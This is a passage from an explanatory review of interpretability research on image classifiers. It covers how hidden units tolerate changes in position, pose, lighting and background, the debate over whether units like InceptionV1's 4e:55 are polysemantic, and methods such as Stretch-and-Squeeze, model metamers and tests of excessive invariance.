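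Singla and Feizi added mild noise to the same regions to see whether ordinary networks relied on them. A standard ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on clean images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the surroundings as from noise on the objects. These tests show how much the networks use the surroundings, but they do not measure how hidden units respond when the surroundings change.

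Other researchers have replaced the entire background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks could often identify the class from the background alone. It also compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both sets of images contained pasted objects, so visible seams could not explain the difference in accuracy.

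In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) gradually varied the mismatch between objects and backgrounds and tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on images with text. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled in the gaps and inserted objects from 918 classes. They measured how unrelated each inserted object was to the background's original class by comparing the weights that ten classifiers used for the two classes. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairs.

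Six representative models chose the correct class out of 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time when shown only backgrounds without the object. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs. These results show that current models identify most objects from the objects themselves but also use the setting.

The steady fall in accuracy partly reflects how the researchers defined distance. Distances based on several other networks' visual features produced the same pattern, but distances based on text or a dictionary's hierarchy of meanings did not. With some backgrounds, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. These were more often human-made scenes, while nature scenes accounted for most of the loss of accuracy.

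Bersch and colleagues also examined one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which keeps a set of activations for each image patch and an additional set, the class token, that gathers information for the final answer. They applied the final classifier to each patch to find its highest-scoring class. In some of the wrong answers, the correct object scored highest for many patches, but the class token moved away from it in the last layer. Using the patches to reassess the answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method.

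In these cases, the network's answer was wrong although the object could still be identified from its hidden activations. Most of the additional errors, however, came from images in which few patches favoured the object. A failure on an unusual background can therefore arise in the hidden activations or in the step from them to the answer, and accuracy alone does not show which.

### Comparing the five changes

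The studies differ in both what they changed and what they measured. The table below lists the closest evidence about hidden activations alongside a result for whole networks.

| Change | Hidden activations | Whole-network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Score of 0.83 for unfamiliar objects, over a layer (Biscione and Bowers) | 84% for shifted letters with ImageNet training, 5% without |
| Size | Unit scores rise when digits appear at more sizes (Madan and colleagues) | Correct answers cluster among close objects (Alcorn and colleagues) |
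| Pose | Unit scores rise with more varied viewpoints (Madan and colleagues) | 70.1% for the best image-only network, 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, choosing between two names (Ollikka and colleagues) |
| Lighting | Two kinds of light distinguishable with 95% accuracy, in a face-identification network (Hill and colleagues) | Differences of 2.29 points, at an accuracy of 3.09% (Alcorn and colleagues) |
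| Surroundings | 160 of 1,160 unit and class pairs respond to something other than the object (Singla and Feizi) | Falls of 9 to 19 points (Bersch and colleagues) |

The evidence is strongest for tolerance of changes in position, because the convolutional design provides much of it and direct measurements agree. The best measurements on single units are for pose, though they concern labelled categories. The evidence for tolerance of lighting changes is weakest in general classifiers. The measurements alone can't be used to rank tolerance across these kinds of change, because a 30° turn and a new background have no common unit.

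One way to compare the effects of pose and lighting is to divide each drop in response by the gap between the channel's average responses to faces and to other images. If a channel averages 10 for frontal faces in good light and 2 for images without faces, the gap is 8. A face in profile that gives 6 loses half the gap, and a dimly lit face that gives 9 loses an eighth. If the response fell to 2, the channel would no longer distinguish the face from other images on average.

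### Tolerance for a category without a label

Nearly all these experiments concern categories that the network learned to name. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether tolerance learned from categories with many examples extends to categories with few. They used 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters and varied the number of training images per class from 4,828 down to 5. In separate experiments, they randomly rotated the characters, changed the brightness of the background, or thickened or thinned the strokes. They applied each change to every class in the same way, so a network could in principle learn a general rule from the large classes.

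They compared the network's class probabilities for an original image, *p*, with those for a changed version, *q*:

D = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

*D* is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the change and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, *D* is 0.23 (using natural logarithms). For all three changes, average *D* was higher for smaller classes, so the networks were less invariant on them. Showing the small classes more often reduced the difference but did not remove it.

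The pattern depended mainly on how much variation the network had seen within a class, rather than on the number of different characters. It remained when every class had the same number of original images and the larger classes only had more altered copies of them.

ImageNet has no class for faces, but roughly 220,000 of its training images contain a face, compared with about 1,300 images for a typical class. A network is therefore trained on faces in many poses and kinds of light, but no label requires it to respond to them all in the same way. The experiment with characters cannot show whether variation is enough to produce a consistent response without a label, because every character had a label.

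Farzmahdi and colleagues tested how training labels affect a network's response to mirror images. They trained two networks on the same photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. A 7 and a mirrored 7 had the same label for the first network and different labels for the second. They then tested both networks on faces, which neither had been trained on. The first network responded alike to left and right profiles to a considerable degree, while the second did so very little.

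Besides seeing mirrored images, the network therefore needed labels that stayed the same when an image was mirrored. Those labels did not have to be for faces. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, with no human faces, also developed the symmetrical response to faces. This is good evidence that training on labelled categories can make a network's responses to an unlabelled category more tolerant, at least for mirror images.

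Biscione and Bowers likewise found that networks trained to name objects at every position gave similar hidden activations for an unfamiliar object wherever it appeared. But when they trained a network on some letters across the whole canvas and others in only one corner, it did not fully recognise the second group elsewhere. The corner may have become a clue to those letters' labels. Training would not reward linking an unlabelled object to a position in this way.

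*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) also found that tolerance matters when a network is transferred to new classes. In tests with synthetic images, performance on the new classes depended strongly on whether the original training had included the same kinds of change, and this mattered more than the number of training images, the architecture or the relationship between the old and new classes.

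The disagreement with Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues may arise because they measured output probabilities, which depend on the weights learned for each class. A class with five examples provides little data for setting those weights well, so a hidden unit can be more tolerant than the output for a rare class. The studies also tested different image changes. A turning head reveals a side that was out of view, which shifting or mirroring an image does not do.

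Channel 151's tolerance of position and mirror images could therefore come largely from training on other objects, while its tolerance of profiles and side lighting probably depends more on the faces in the training images. An experiment could separate these two influences by training a network on images with every non-frontal face removed, but with dogs, cars and other objects still in all their usual poses, and then measuring how strongly the resulting face unit responds to profiles.

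## Whether a unit responds to one category or to several things

Calling channel 151 a face unit could be wrong even if it responded equally strongly to every face, whatever the face's size, pose, lighting or surroundings, because it might respond just as strongly to things that are not faces. Yosinski and colleagues saw it respond to cats and lions as well as people, and saw another channel in the same layer respond to both dogs' faces and printed flowers.

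Researchers cannot tell from activations alone whether a unit is invariant or polysemantic, because the judgement also depends on which categories they have in mind. They call a unit invariant if its activation is 10 for both a frontal face and a profile, because the word "face" covers both pictures. They call it polysemantic if its activation is 10 for both a dog's face and a flower, because no familiar word covers both. If the dog's face and the flower turn out to share a shape, the same unit could count as an invariant detector of that shape.

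### High scores and false alarms

Gale and colleagues tested AlexNet's units against fairly narrow categories, the 1,000 classes the network had learned to name. They recorded how 233 channels in conv5 and nearly 5,000 units in fc6 and fc7 responded to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They calculated several measures of selectivity for each channel and unit.

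The measures gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a very high selectivity index, above 0.9, but no unit in the three layers had a recall at perfect precision above 8%. The unit that reached 8% had an index of 0.9, and 97% of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did.

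The fc6 unit with 59 monarchs among its top 60 images also had a high informedness, 0.82, at its best threshold. Yet almost all the images above that threshold showed something other than a monarch. This can happen because the test set had only 1,241 monarchs and about 720,000 other images. A unit that fires on 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other images has an informedness of 0.82, but those percentages amount to about 1,100 monarchs and 58,000 other images. For every unit that Gale and colleagues examined, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold came from other classes.

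Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion is too strong for a category as common as faces, which appear in 17% of ImageNet's photographs. At the same rates, with 90% of face images and 8% of other images above a face unit's threshold, about 70% of the images above it would contain a face. The low recall at perfect precision is harder to dismiss. A single odd picture can sharply lower that recall, but they found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

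The result also depends on comparing each unit with a named class. Gale and colleagues suggest that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If they had known the feature and labelled the images for it, the unit might have had few false alarms.

In a separate experiment, volunteers looked at images synthesised to activate a unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of them said yes for 59% of the readout units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in conv5 and fc6. The volunteers saw dogs in the images synthesised for channel 183 of conv5, and the photograph that activated the channel most showed a flat-coated retriever. However, the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". The volunteers had instructions to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture,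 so a unit with a clear preference for one shape would have failed this test.

### Several kinds of preferred image

A single synthesised image may not show everything that activates a unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, therefore synthesised several images for each unit, using the network in which Yosinski and colleagues had found channel 151. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images, out of a set of 50,000, that activated it most and sorted them into ten groups of images that produced similar activations in the network. For each group, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre, then adjusted the pixels of that average to raise the unit's activation.

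For the readout unit "grocery store", the method produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. These pictures have little in common, but the label fits them all. In the first two hidden layers, the preferred images of a single unit did not differ noticeably in kind. From the third layer on, they differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of object.

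One unit in fc6 had a preferred image that looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most included both, along with whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested the description "something underwater". They could not tell whether the unit combines these things or whether their grouping had failed to separate them, and two other visualisation methods did not answer the question. The unit might also respond to the blue-green water itself, as a channel studied by Zeiler and Fergus responded to grass. A photograph of empty water would test this.

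Nguyen and colleagues cite the face unit, which responds to both humans and lions, as another example of a unit that prefers several kinds of image. Their method can reveal this variety but cannot count the kinds, because they fixed the number of groups in advance, so even a unit with a single preference would get ten starting images. Some very different starting images, such as a photocopier and a truck, led to the same result, a yellow dog.

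### The cat-and-car unit

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, or 4e:55. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that these did not share a feature, because the images that activated the unit most strongly showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) used the example to explain to general readers why a network's units do not match familiar concepts.

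The leading explanation for such units was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. For example, a hypothetical network with four units could store six features by having each feature activate a different pair of units (four units form six pairs). Cat faces might activate units 1 and 2, and car fronts units 1 and 3. Each unit would then respond to three features. A later unit could still detect cats by adding the activations of units 1 and 2, subtracting 1.5 and applying the rectifier. If active units output 1, a cat gives 0.5 and a car gives zero.

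The arrangement fails when a car appears with the feature that activates units 2 and 4. Units 1 and 2 are then both active, so the later unit fires even though there is no cat. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that rarely occur together. Under superposition, features that share a unit also need not resemble one another, so there would be no reason to look for something cats and cars have in common.

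Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire and a co-author of *Zoom In*, rejected this explanation in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He now thinks that 4e:55 responds to a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the unit, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata said he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the network for thousands of hours.

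The pool table is stronger evidence for the V-shape explanation than the bullet train. A bullet train's nose looks a little like the front of a car, so a unit for cats and cars might respond to it anyway, but a pool table resembles neither. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds V-shaped flames, which also fit the V-shape explanation much better than an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars.

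However, Cammarata recognised the V in images that already activated the unit, and a description chosen in this way will usually fit the images it was based on. The description also needs to be more exact. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) calls 4e:55 a unit for pointy objects and reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, but a dobermann's face also narrows towards the nose. To test the idea, researchers would need to define the shape, have people mark it in new photographs without seeing the activations, and then calculate the unit's hit and false-alarm rates.

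On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If the unit responds only to the V, a plain V on a blank background should activate it about as strongly as a cat does. If it detects cats and cars because of the V they share, whiskers and headlights could add to the response, and a plain V might produce only a weak one. The revised version is easier to reconcile with the preferred images that Olah and colleagues described, and it is closer to their original description because the unit still responds to two kinds of object.

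### Poses, offshoots and a redesigned network

Cammarata treats 4e:55 as one example among many. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he writes that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that each detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. Such a unit is almost the reverse of the face unit that Yosinski and colleagues described, which is supposed to respond to a category whatever the pose. Sorting a pose unit's preferred images by object would make it look polysemantic, although it responds consistently to one property.

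Other units respond to things that do not all share one visible property. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit gains new, related responses during training. His example is a language-model unit that detected the letters "iy" and came to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each new response is related to an earlier one, although "do it yourself" does not contain "iy". Under superposition, a unit can instead combine unrelated features.

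Researchers can test the difference by saving copies of a network throughout training and comparing a unit's responses at each stage. Channel 151 might have begun as a detector of dogs' faces, which help AlexNet recognize its many dog classes, and later extended to people. If so, the channel should respond to dogs but not yet to people in early copies of the network. If its responses to unrelated things appeared at the same time, with no intermediate cases, it would be harder to explain one as an offshoot of another.

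Cammarata also reconsiders connections that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog units. In the four-unit network above, a later unit has to combine two activations to recover "cat". Cammarata reports that no later unit in InceptionV1 combines the dog units to recover "car". He also knows of no other published example of this kind. If he is right, *Zoom In* is much weaker evidence for superposition than researchers had thought, though superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network.

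Researchers had found almost no units that were easy to interpret in InceptionV1's last hidden layer. He trained a version with the same number of units and the same training images, but added architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In this version, he found 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

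These experiments are stronger evidence than the rereading of a single unit. If a shortage of units forces a network to mix unrelated features, the smallest versions should have mixed them most, and changing only the architecture should have made little difference. The results suggest that the shortage was not the main reason the last layer was hard to understand. They do not directly show what happened in the original network, because units in a different architecture may learn different things. Cammarata therefore retrained the original design and followed the units that were hardest to interpret. He reports that they came to respond to related features rather than arbitrary combinations.

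"Easy to interpret" is a judgement about how well a description fits, and it does not give a false-alarm rate. The figure of 99 to 100% is also not comparable with the result of Gale and colleagues, whose volunteers found common objects for fewer than 5% of hidden units. Those volunteers were looking at AlexNet and were told to reject shapes, whereas Cammarata accepts a shape or a pose as a good description.

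### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a unit with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The weakness described in this objection is real. Almost any collection of images has something in common if the description is broad enough, and each added offshoot makes it easier to explain away a counterexample. A unit that responds to cats, cars and flames could be a detector of V shapes. If it also responded to clocks, someone might call it a detector of strong outlines. A description is informative only if it also predicts which images will not activate the unit, which is why it matters so much that round shapes suppress 4e:55.

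A unit with a single meaning is usually called "monosemantic", and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) makes the disagreement more precise by distinguishing five criteria for the term. A unit may fire on a coherent set of images, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role in the network, or resist division into smaller components. It can meet one criterion and fail another. "V shapes" is a short description of 4e:55, but if cats without a V also activate the unit, it does not reliably detect V shapes. It could also play more than one causal role later in the network, for example by raising the scores for both cats and cars.

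Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, since a unit's effect can depend on which others are active. A better description of the unit would not solve this problem. Research on combinations of units gives some support to his concern. Gorton (2024) found that, in the early layers of InceptionV1, at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

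Several other critics thought the essay promised too much, according to MIT Technology Review's report of 19 October, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the most capable models is still not understood. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that questions remain about how much combinations of units matter.

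Much of this argument concerns language models, as does the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Hilton's estimate, for example, has little bearing on 4e:55. For image classifiers, the most plausible reading is that some units researchers called polysemantic respond to things that share a feature nobody had looked for. The number of such units depends on how exact the description of the feature must be and how many exceptions it may have.

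### Face cells and general features

The V-shape explanation has a parallel in research on monkeys. Their inferotemporal cortex, a region at the side of the brain involved in recognising objects, contains face cells, which respond more to faces than to other things but also respond to some objects. Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, found that general object features explained the responses to objects better than likeness to a face did.

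A simple model shows how a cell can prefer faces without detecting them as such. Many researchers describe a cell's response *r* as a weighted sum of an image's features:

r = c · f = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The features *f* come from a late layer of a network trained to classify objects, and the weights *c* belong to the cell. Consider a hypothetical cell with a weight of 3 for a rounded outline and 2 for a pair of dark spots. A face has both features and produces a response of 5, while a clock produces 3, the front of a car 2 and a book 0. The cell responds most to the face, but neither weight applies only to faces. It responds to the clock because of the outline, even if nobody would say that the clock looks like a face.

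Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested whether one set of weights can explain a cell's responses to both faces and objects. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, described each image with 60 features derived from AlexNet's layer fc6, and fitted each cell's weights separately for faces and objects. Averaged over most of the response, a cell's face weights and object weights were almost unrelated.

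Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the weights for faces and for objects were similar, and both favoured features typical of faces. The weights for faces then changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In one of the brain areas studied, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preferences along the two main dimensions, while the weights for objects stayed much the same. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to telling faces apart.

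These findings partly reconcile two views of face cells. Features shared with other objects explain the early response, as Vinken and colleagues would expect, but the later response to faces follows rules that apply only to faces. AlexNet computes each activation once, so it has no later phase in which its units' preferences could change. If the comparison with monkeys holds, channel 151 should resemble the early response more than the later one, and its preference for faces would then likely come from a combination of general features.

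Such a combination could also tolerate changes of view. In *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex*, Nam, Sato and colleagues (2021) used selected fragments of natural images to explain both face responses that depend on the view and ones that don't. A cell can respond steadily as the head turns if it detects a fragment that stays visible, even if it doesn't detect the whole face.

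### Faces without the shape, and the shape without a face

Suppose that a unit's activation depends only on how strongly an image contains some shape, which is written *s(x)*:

a(x) = g(s(x))

If every face contains the shape to the same degree, whatever its pose or lighting, *a(x)* is the same for every face. Both this unit and a true face detector would pass all the invariance tests described earlier. Testing more faces or varying pose and lighting further cannot distinguish them, because the face and the shape always occur together.

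Ordinary selectivity tests may not help much either. If 990 of 1,000 face photographs contain the shape, and only 20 of 1,000 other photographs do, a unit that responds only to the shape has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 2% for faces. Separating the two explanations requires images that contain only the face or only the shape. The table gives invented responses for four simple kinds of unit.

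| Image | Responds to faces | Responds to the shape | Needs both | Responds to either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with the shape | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Face without the shape | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shape without a face | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary photographs mostly belong in the top and bottom rows, where all four units respond identically. The middle rows show the differences. Real units will rarely match one column exactly, but researchers can calculate how much the face and the shape each contribute on average:

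face effect = ½[(a₁₁ − a₀₁) + (a₁₀ − a₀₀)]

shape effect = ½[(a₁₁ − a₁₀) + (a₀₁ − a₀₀)]

The first subscript is 1 if the image has a face, and the second is 1 if it has the shape. If a unit's responses for the four rows are 10, 7, 3 and 1, in order, its face effect is 6.5 and its shape effect is 2.5. It responds mainly to faces and more weakly to the shape.

Much of the test for 4e:55 could be done with existing photographs. ImageNet has separate classes for Persian cats, which have round faces, and Siamese cats, whose faces are more wedge-shaped. If the unit responds to the V, it should respond more to the Siamese cats and should also fire for a folded paper aeroplane or a slice of pizza. If it responds to cats as such, it should respond similarly to both breeds and only weakly to the pizza. Cars photographed from the side could be compared with cars seen at an angle in a similar way.

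Channel 151 is harder to test because nobody has established which shape it might respond to. If the shape is a pair of dark spots on a lighter oval, a photographic negative keeps the face recognisable but makes the spots light and the oval dark. An electrical socket has the spots without a face. A drawing of two dots in an oval is less useful, since many people would call it a face. Researchers would therefore need to ask people which images show faces before looking at the activations.

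Altering a photograph can also lower the response because the result looks unlike anything in the training set. A fair test would include alterations of similar size that leave the face intact, such as a negative of the background alone. Researchers could also alter the face gradually, such as by lightening the eyes in steps, and compare the unit's activation with the share of people who still see a face. If the activation falls long before people stop seeing a face, the unit depends more on the dark eyes than on the category.

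The weights leading into the unit provide another test. A V detector should get its input mainly from earlier units that detect slanted edges, whatever object those edges belong to. A unit that combines cats and cars should have separate inputs for whiskers and headlights, much as InceptionV1's dog-head circuit has separate inputs for left-facing and right-facing heads. Switching off the inputs for cat parts should remove the response to cats and leave the response to cars mostly unchanged. If both responses weaken, the unit probably relies on something that cats and cars share.

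## Images that keep a unit's response but do not show the category

Researchers can search for varied images that keep a face-responsive unit's activation steady without first guessing what else might activate it. If the search finds images in which people see no face, the unit responds to more than the category. By contrast, to make test images that separate a face from a shape that usually accompanies it, someone must already suspect that shape.

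For any unit, many different images produce the same activation. A unit that computes p + 2q from two pixels gives 1.1 for the values 0.9 and 0.1, and also for 0.1 and 0.5. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues prove in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) that for a smoothly varying output, the images with the same value generally form a set with only one dimension fewer than the space of all images. AlexNet's input has about 155,000 numbers, so images that share an activation can still vary in almost as many dimensions. This would be true even of a perfect face detector, so the size of the set is not evidence that a unit fails to detect its category, but what the images show can be.

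### Stretch-and-Squeeze

The method of Tausani and colleagues, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a target unit and a reference image, usually the unit's preferred image. A separate network, the generator, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. It learned from natural images, which makes its pictures look somewhat like photographs. The search makes pictures from 50 random lists and runs them through the network under test. It then creates new lists that resemble the best 30% and repeats the process up to 500 times. The best pictures are those that come closest to meeting two goals:

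minimise over x: ( −‖h(x) − h(x\*)‖ , |a(x) − a(x\*)| )

Here x\* is the reference image, *a* is the target unit's activation, and *h* lists all the activations at a chosen earlier stage, or the pixel values if that stage is the input. Minimising the first term makes the distance from the reference as large as possible (the stretch), while minimising the second keeps the activation close to its reference value (the squeeze).

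The search aims for a large distance and a small activation gap, and these two goals conflict. It compares pictures on each measure separately, because adding them up would require deciding how much distance is worth how much activation. Suppose picture A has a distance of 200 and an activation gap of 3, B has 180 and 5, and C has 250 and 6. A beats B on both measures. Neither A nor C beats the other, since C has the larger distance but also the larger gap. The search breaks the tie in favor of the smaller gap, so it ranks A first.

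Tausani and colleagues tried this on 77 readout units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. An adversarial example is an image with a change that is too small for people to notice but alters a network's answer. Adversarial training generates such images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

When the researchers stretched the preferred image in pixel space, activation fell by 34% on average, and the new images were an average distance of 271 from the original. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs of the same class are about 143 apart, and an all-black image is 388 from an all-white one. The largest rotations, shifts and size changes the researchers tried lowered activation much more while changing the pixels less, so preset transformations miss much of the variation these units tolerate.

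A response that falls by a third is hardly constant. However, a synthesised preferred image can activate a unit more than any photograph does, and most of the images the search found still produced activations in the top 0.1% of those for natural images. The search therefore shows which changes keep a response high, which is a weaker property than keeping it constant.

Reversing both goals turns the search into one for adversarial examples, which stay close to the reference but change the activation as much as possible. For the same 77 units, this search lowered activation by 111% on average at a distance of only 72. Activation could fall below zero because readout units have no rectifier. A unit that keeps its response through a large change to the image can therefore lose it entirely after a much smaller one.

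The changes a unit tolerated depended on where the researchers measured the distance between images. Increasing the distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Increasing it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and increasing it in a late layer changed the object's pose or produced several objects. This is plausible because distance in a late layer reflects only differences that affect the activations there. Darkening a picture, for example, changes every pixel but may have little effect on a late layer.

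These descriptions are approximate, because stretching the pixels also changed the size of objects. But the three sets of images differ enough that a classifier given only the finished images identified which stage had been stretched more than 80% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance.

### What people and other networks recognised

To test whether the images still showed the category, Tausani and colleagues ran new searches from photographs of 12 ImageNet classes, such as goldfish, cups and grand pianos. Each search targeted the readout unit for the photograph's class. Twenty-five people saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose one of the 12 class names.

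They recognised images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than images from a standard one. For the adversarially trained network, they recognised images best when the search had stretched the pixels, and less well at deeper stages. For the standard network, the late-stage images were the easiest to recognise.

Six other types of network, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, took the same test. Guessing would give 8%.

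| Source of the images | Stretched stage | Recognised by standard networks | Recognised by adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Middle | 48% | 26% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Late | 78% | 64% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Middle | 72% | 86% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Late | 72% | 89% |

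The first row is the strongest evidence against the standard network, whose readout unit for "cup" can respond strongly to a picture in which most other networks do not detect a cup. Adversarial training largely corrects this for changes to the pixels. Its advantage is smaller for late-stage changes, and standard observers even did slightly better on the standard network's images.

All these results concern readout units, which have labels that people can judge the images against. Tausani and colleagues also searched for images that activate hidden units. They used 50 units in each of two layers and stretched only the pixels. The images tended to preserve one region, which showed the feature the unit responded to, while the rest varied. There was no recognition test because hidden units have no category names.

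Pixel distance is also less informative for a hidden unit. A single position in AlexNet's conv5 draws on a patch 163 pixels wide, about half the area of the image, so a search can change the other half without affecting the response. A unit can also tolerate specific kinds of change within its patch. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* describes early units in VGG-19 that tolerate smooth local warping of their preferred pattern. Neither study started with a hidden face unit and tested whether people still saw a face.

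### Matching a whole layer

Metamers are lights that look the same colour despite containing different mixtures of wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded all the activations that a natural image produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activations there. Later stages receive only those activations, so their activations matched too, and the network gave both images the same class.

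Matching a whole layer's activations is a much stricter requirement than keeping one unit's response. A metamer of a face photograph at conv5 would have to match 43,264 activations, including all 169 in channel 151. If people could not see a face in it, the image would be evidence against every claim that a unit in that layer detects faces.

Feather and colleagues made metamers from ten image classifiers with ordinary training. Each metamer was an image generated to produce nearly the same response as a photograph at one stage of a network. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with labels is not the cause of this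 drop. Training on images that discourage reliance on texture did not make metamers easier to recognise.

Adversarial training made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, although those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Blurring before skipping positions, as in Zhang's networks, also helped in AlexNet, but mainly at intermediate stages.

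Other networks also usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. A network therefore ignores some information that other networks use to recognise objects. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that metamers that matched late layers in several networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

Whether networks recognise these images also depends on the type of search. Tausani and colleagues made metamers from their own photographs and found that standard networks recognised only 31% of those from a late layer of the standard ResNet-50, compared with 78% of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images, even though the metamers were much closer to the original photographs in that layer. The most likely explanation is that Stretch-and-Squeeze uses a generator that keeps its images fairly natural, while a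 metamer starts as noise and may keep any noise that does not affect the network's response.

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) describes a modified search that can make any network appear to share very little invariance with people. The number of odd images a search returns therefore depends on how strongly the search favors them.

### Too much invariance

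Adversarial examples usually serve as evidence that networks are too sensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that networks are also too invariant, because they ignore changes that alter what a person sees. If x′ is a changed version of image x, the two failures are:

too sensitive: person(x′) = person(x), but network(x′) ≠ network(x)

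too invariant: person(x′) ≠ person(x), but network(x′) = network(x)

Researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's class scores.

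The classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-18, so poor training doesn't explain the failure. An approximate version of the test also worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the loss function, which rewards a network for predicting the label but gives little reward for using more cues once one is enough. They tested this by adding a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors when the pixel was present, but misclassified 73.8% of images when it was removed, although a person could still read every digit.

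They then trained the reversible network with an additional penalty whenever the class could be predicted from the ignored numbers. Its error on images without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. The loss function is evidently part of the cause, though the network still misclassified about a third of these images.

The argument applies even more strongly to a hidden face unit, which has no label of its own. If a pair of dark spots is enough to find faces in the training photographs, the network may perform just as well with a unit that ignores noses and mouths.

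Balasubramanian and colleagues found excessive invariance in ordinary networks by moving one image gradually towards another. Let Δ be the difference between the current image and the target, and *g* the direction in which the loss for the original class rises fastest. Each step follows only the part of Δ that leaves the loss unchanged, to a first approximation:

Δ⊥ = Δ − g(g · Δ)/‖g‖²

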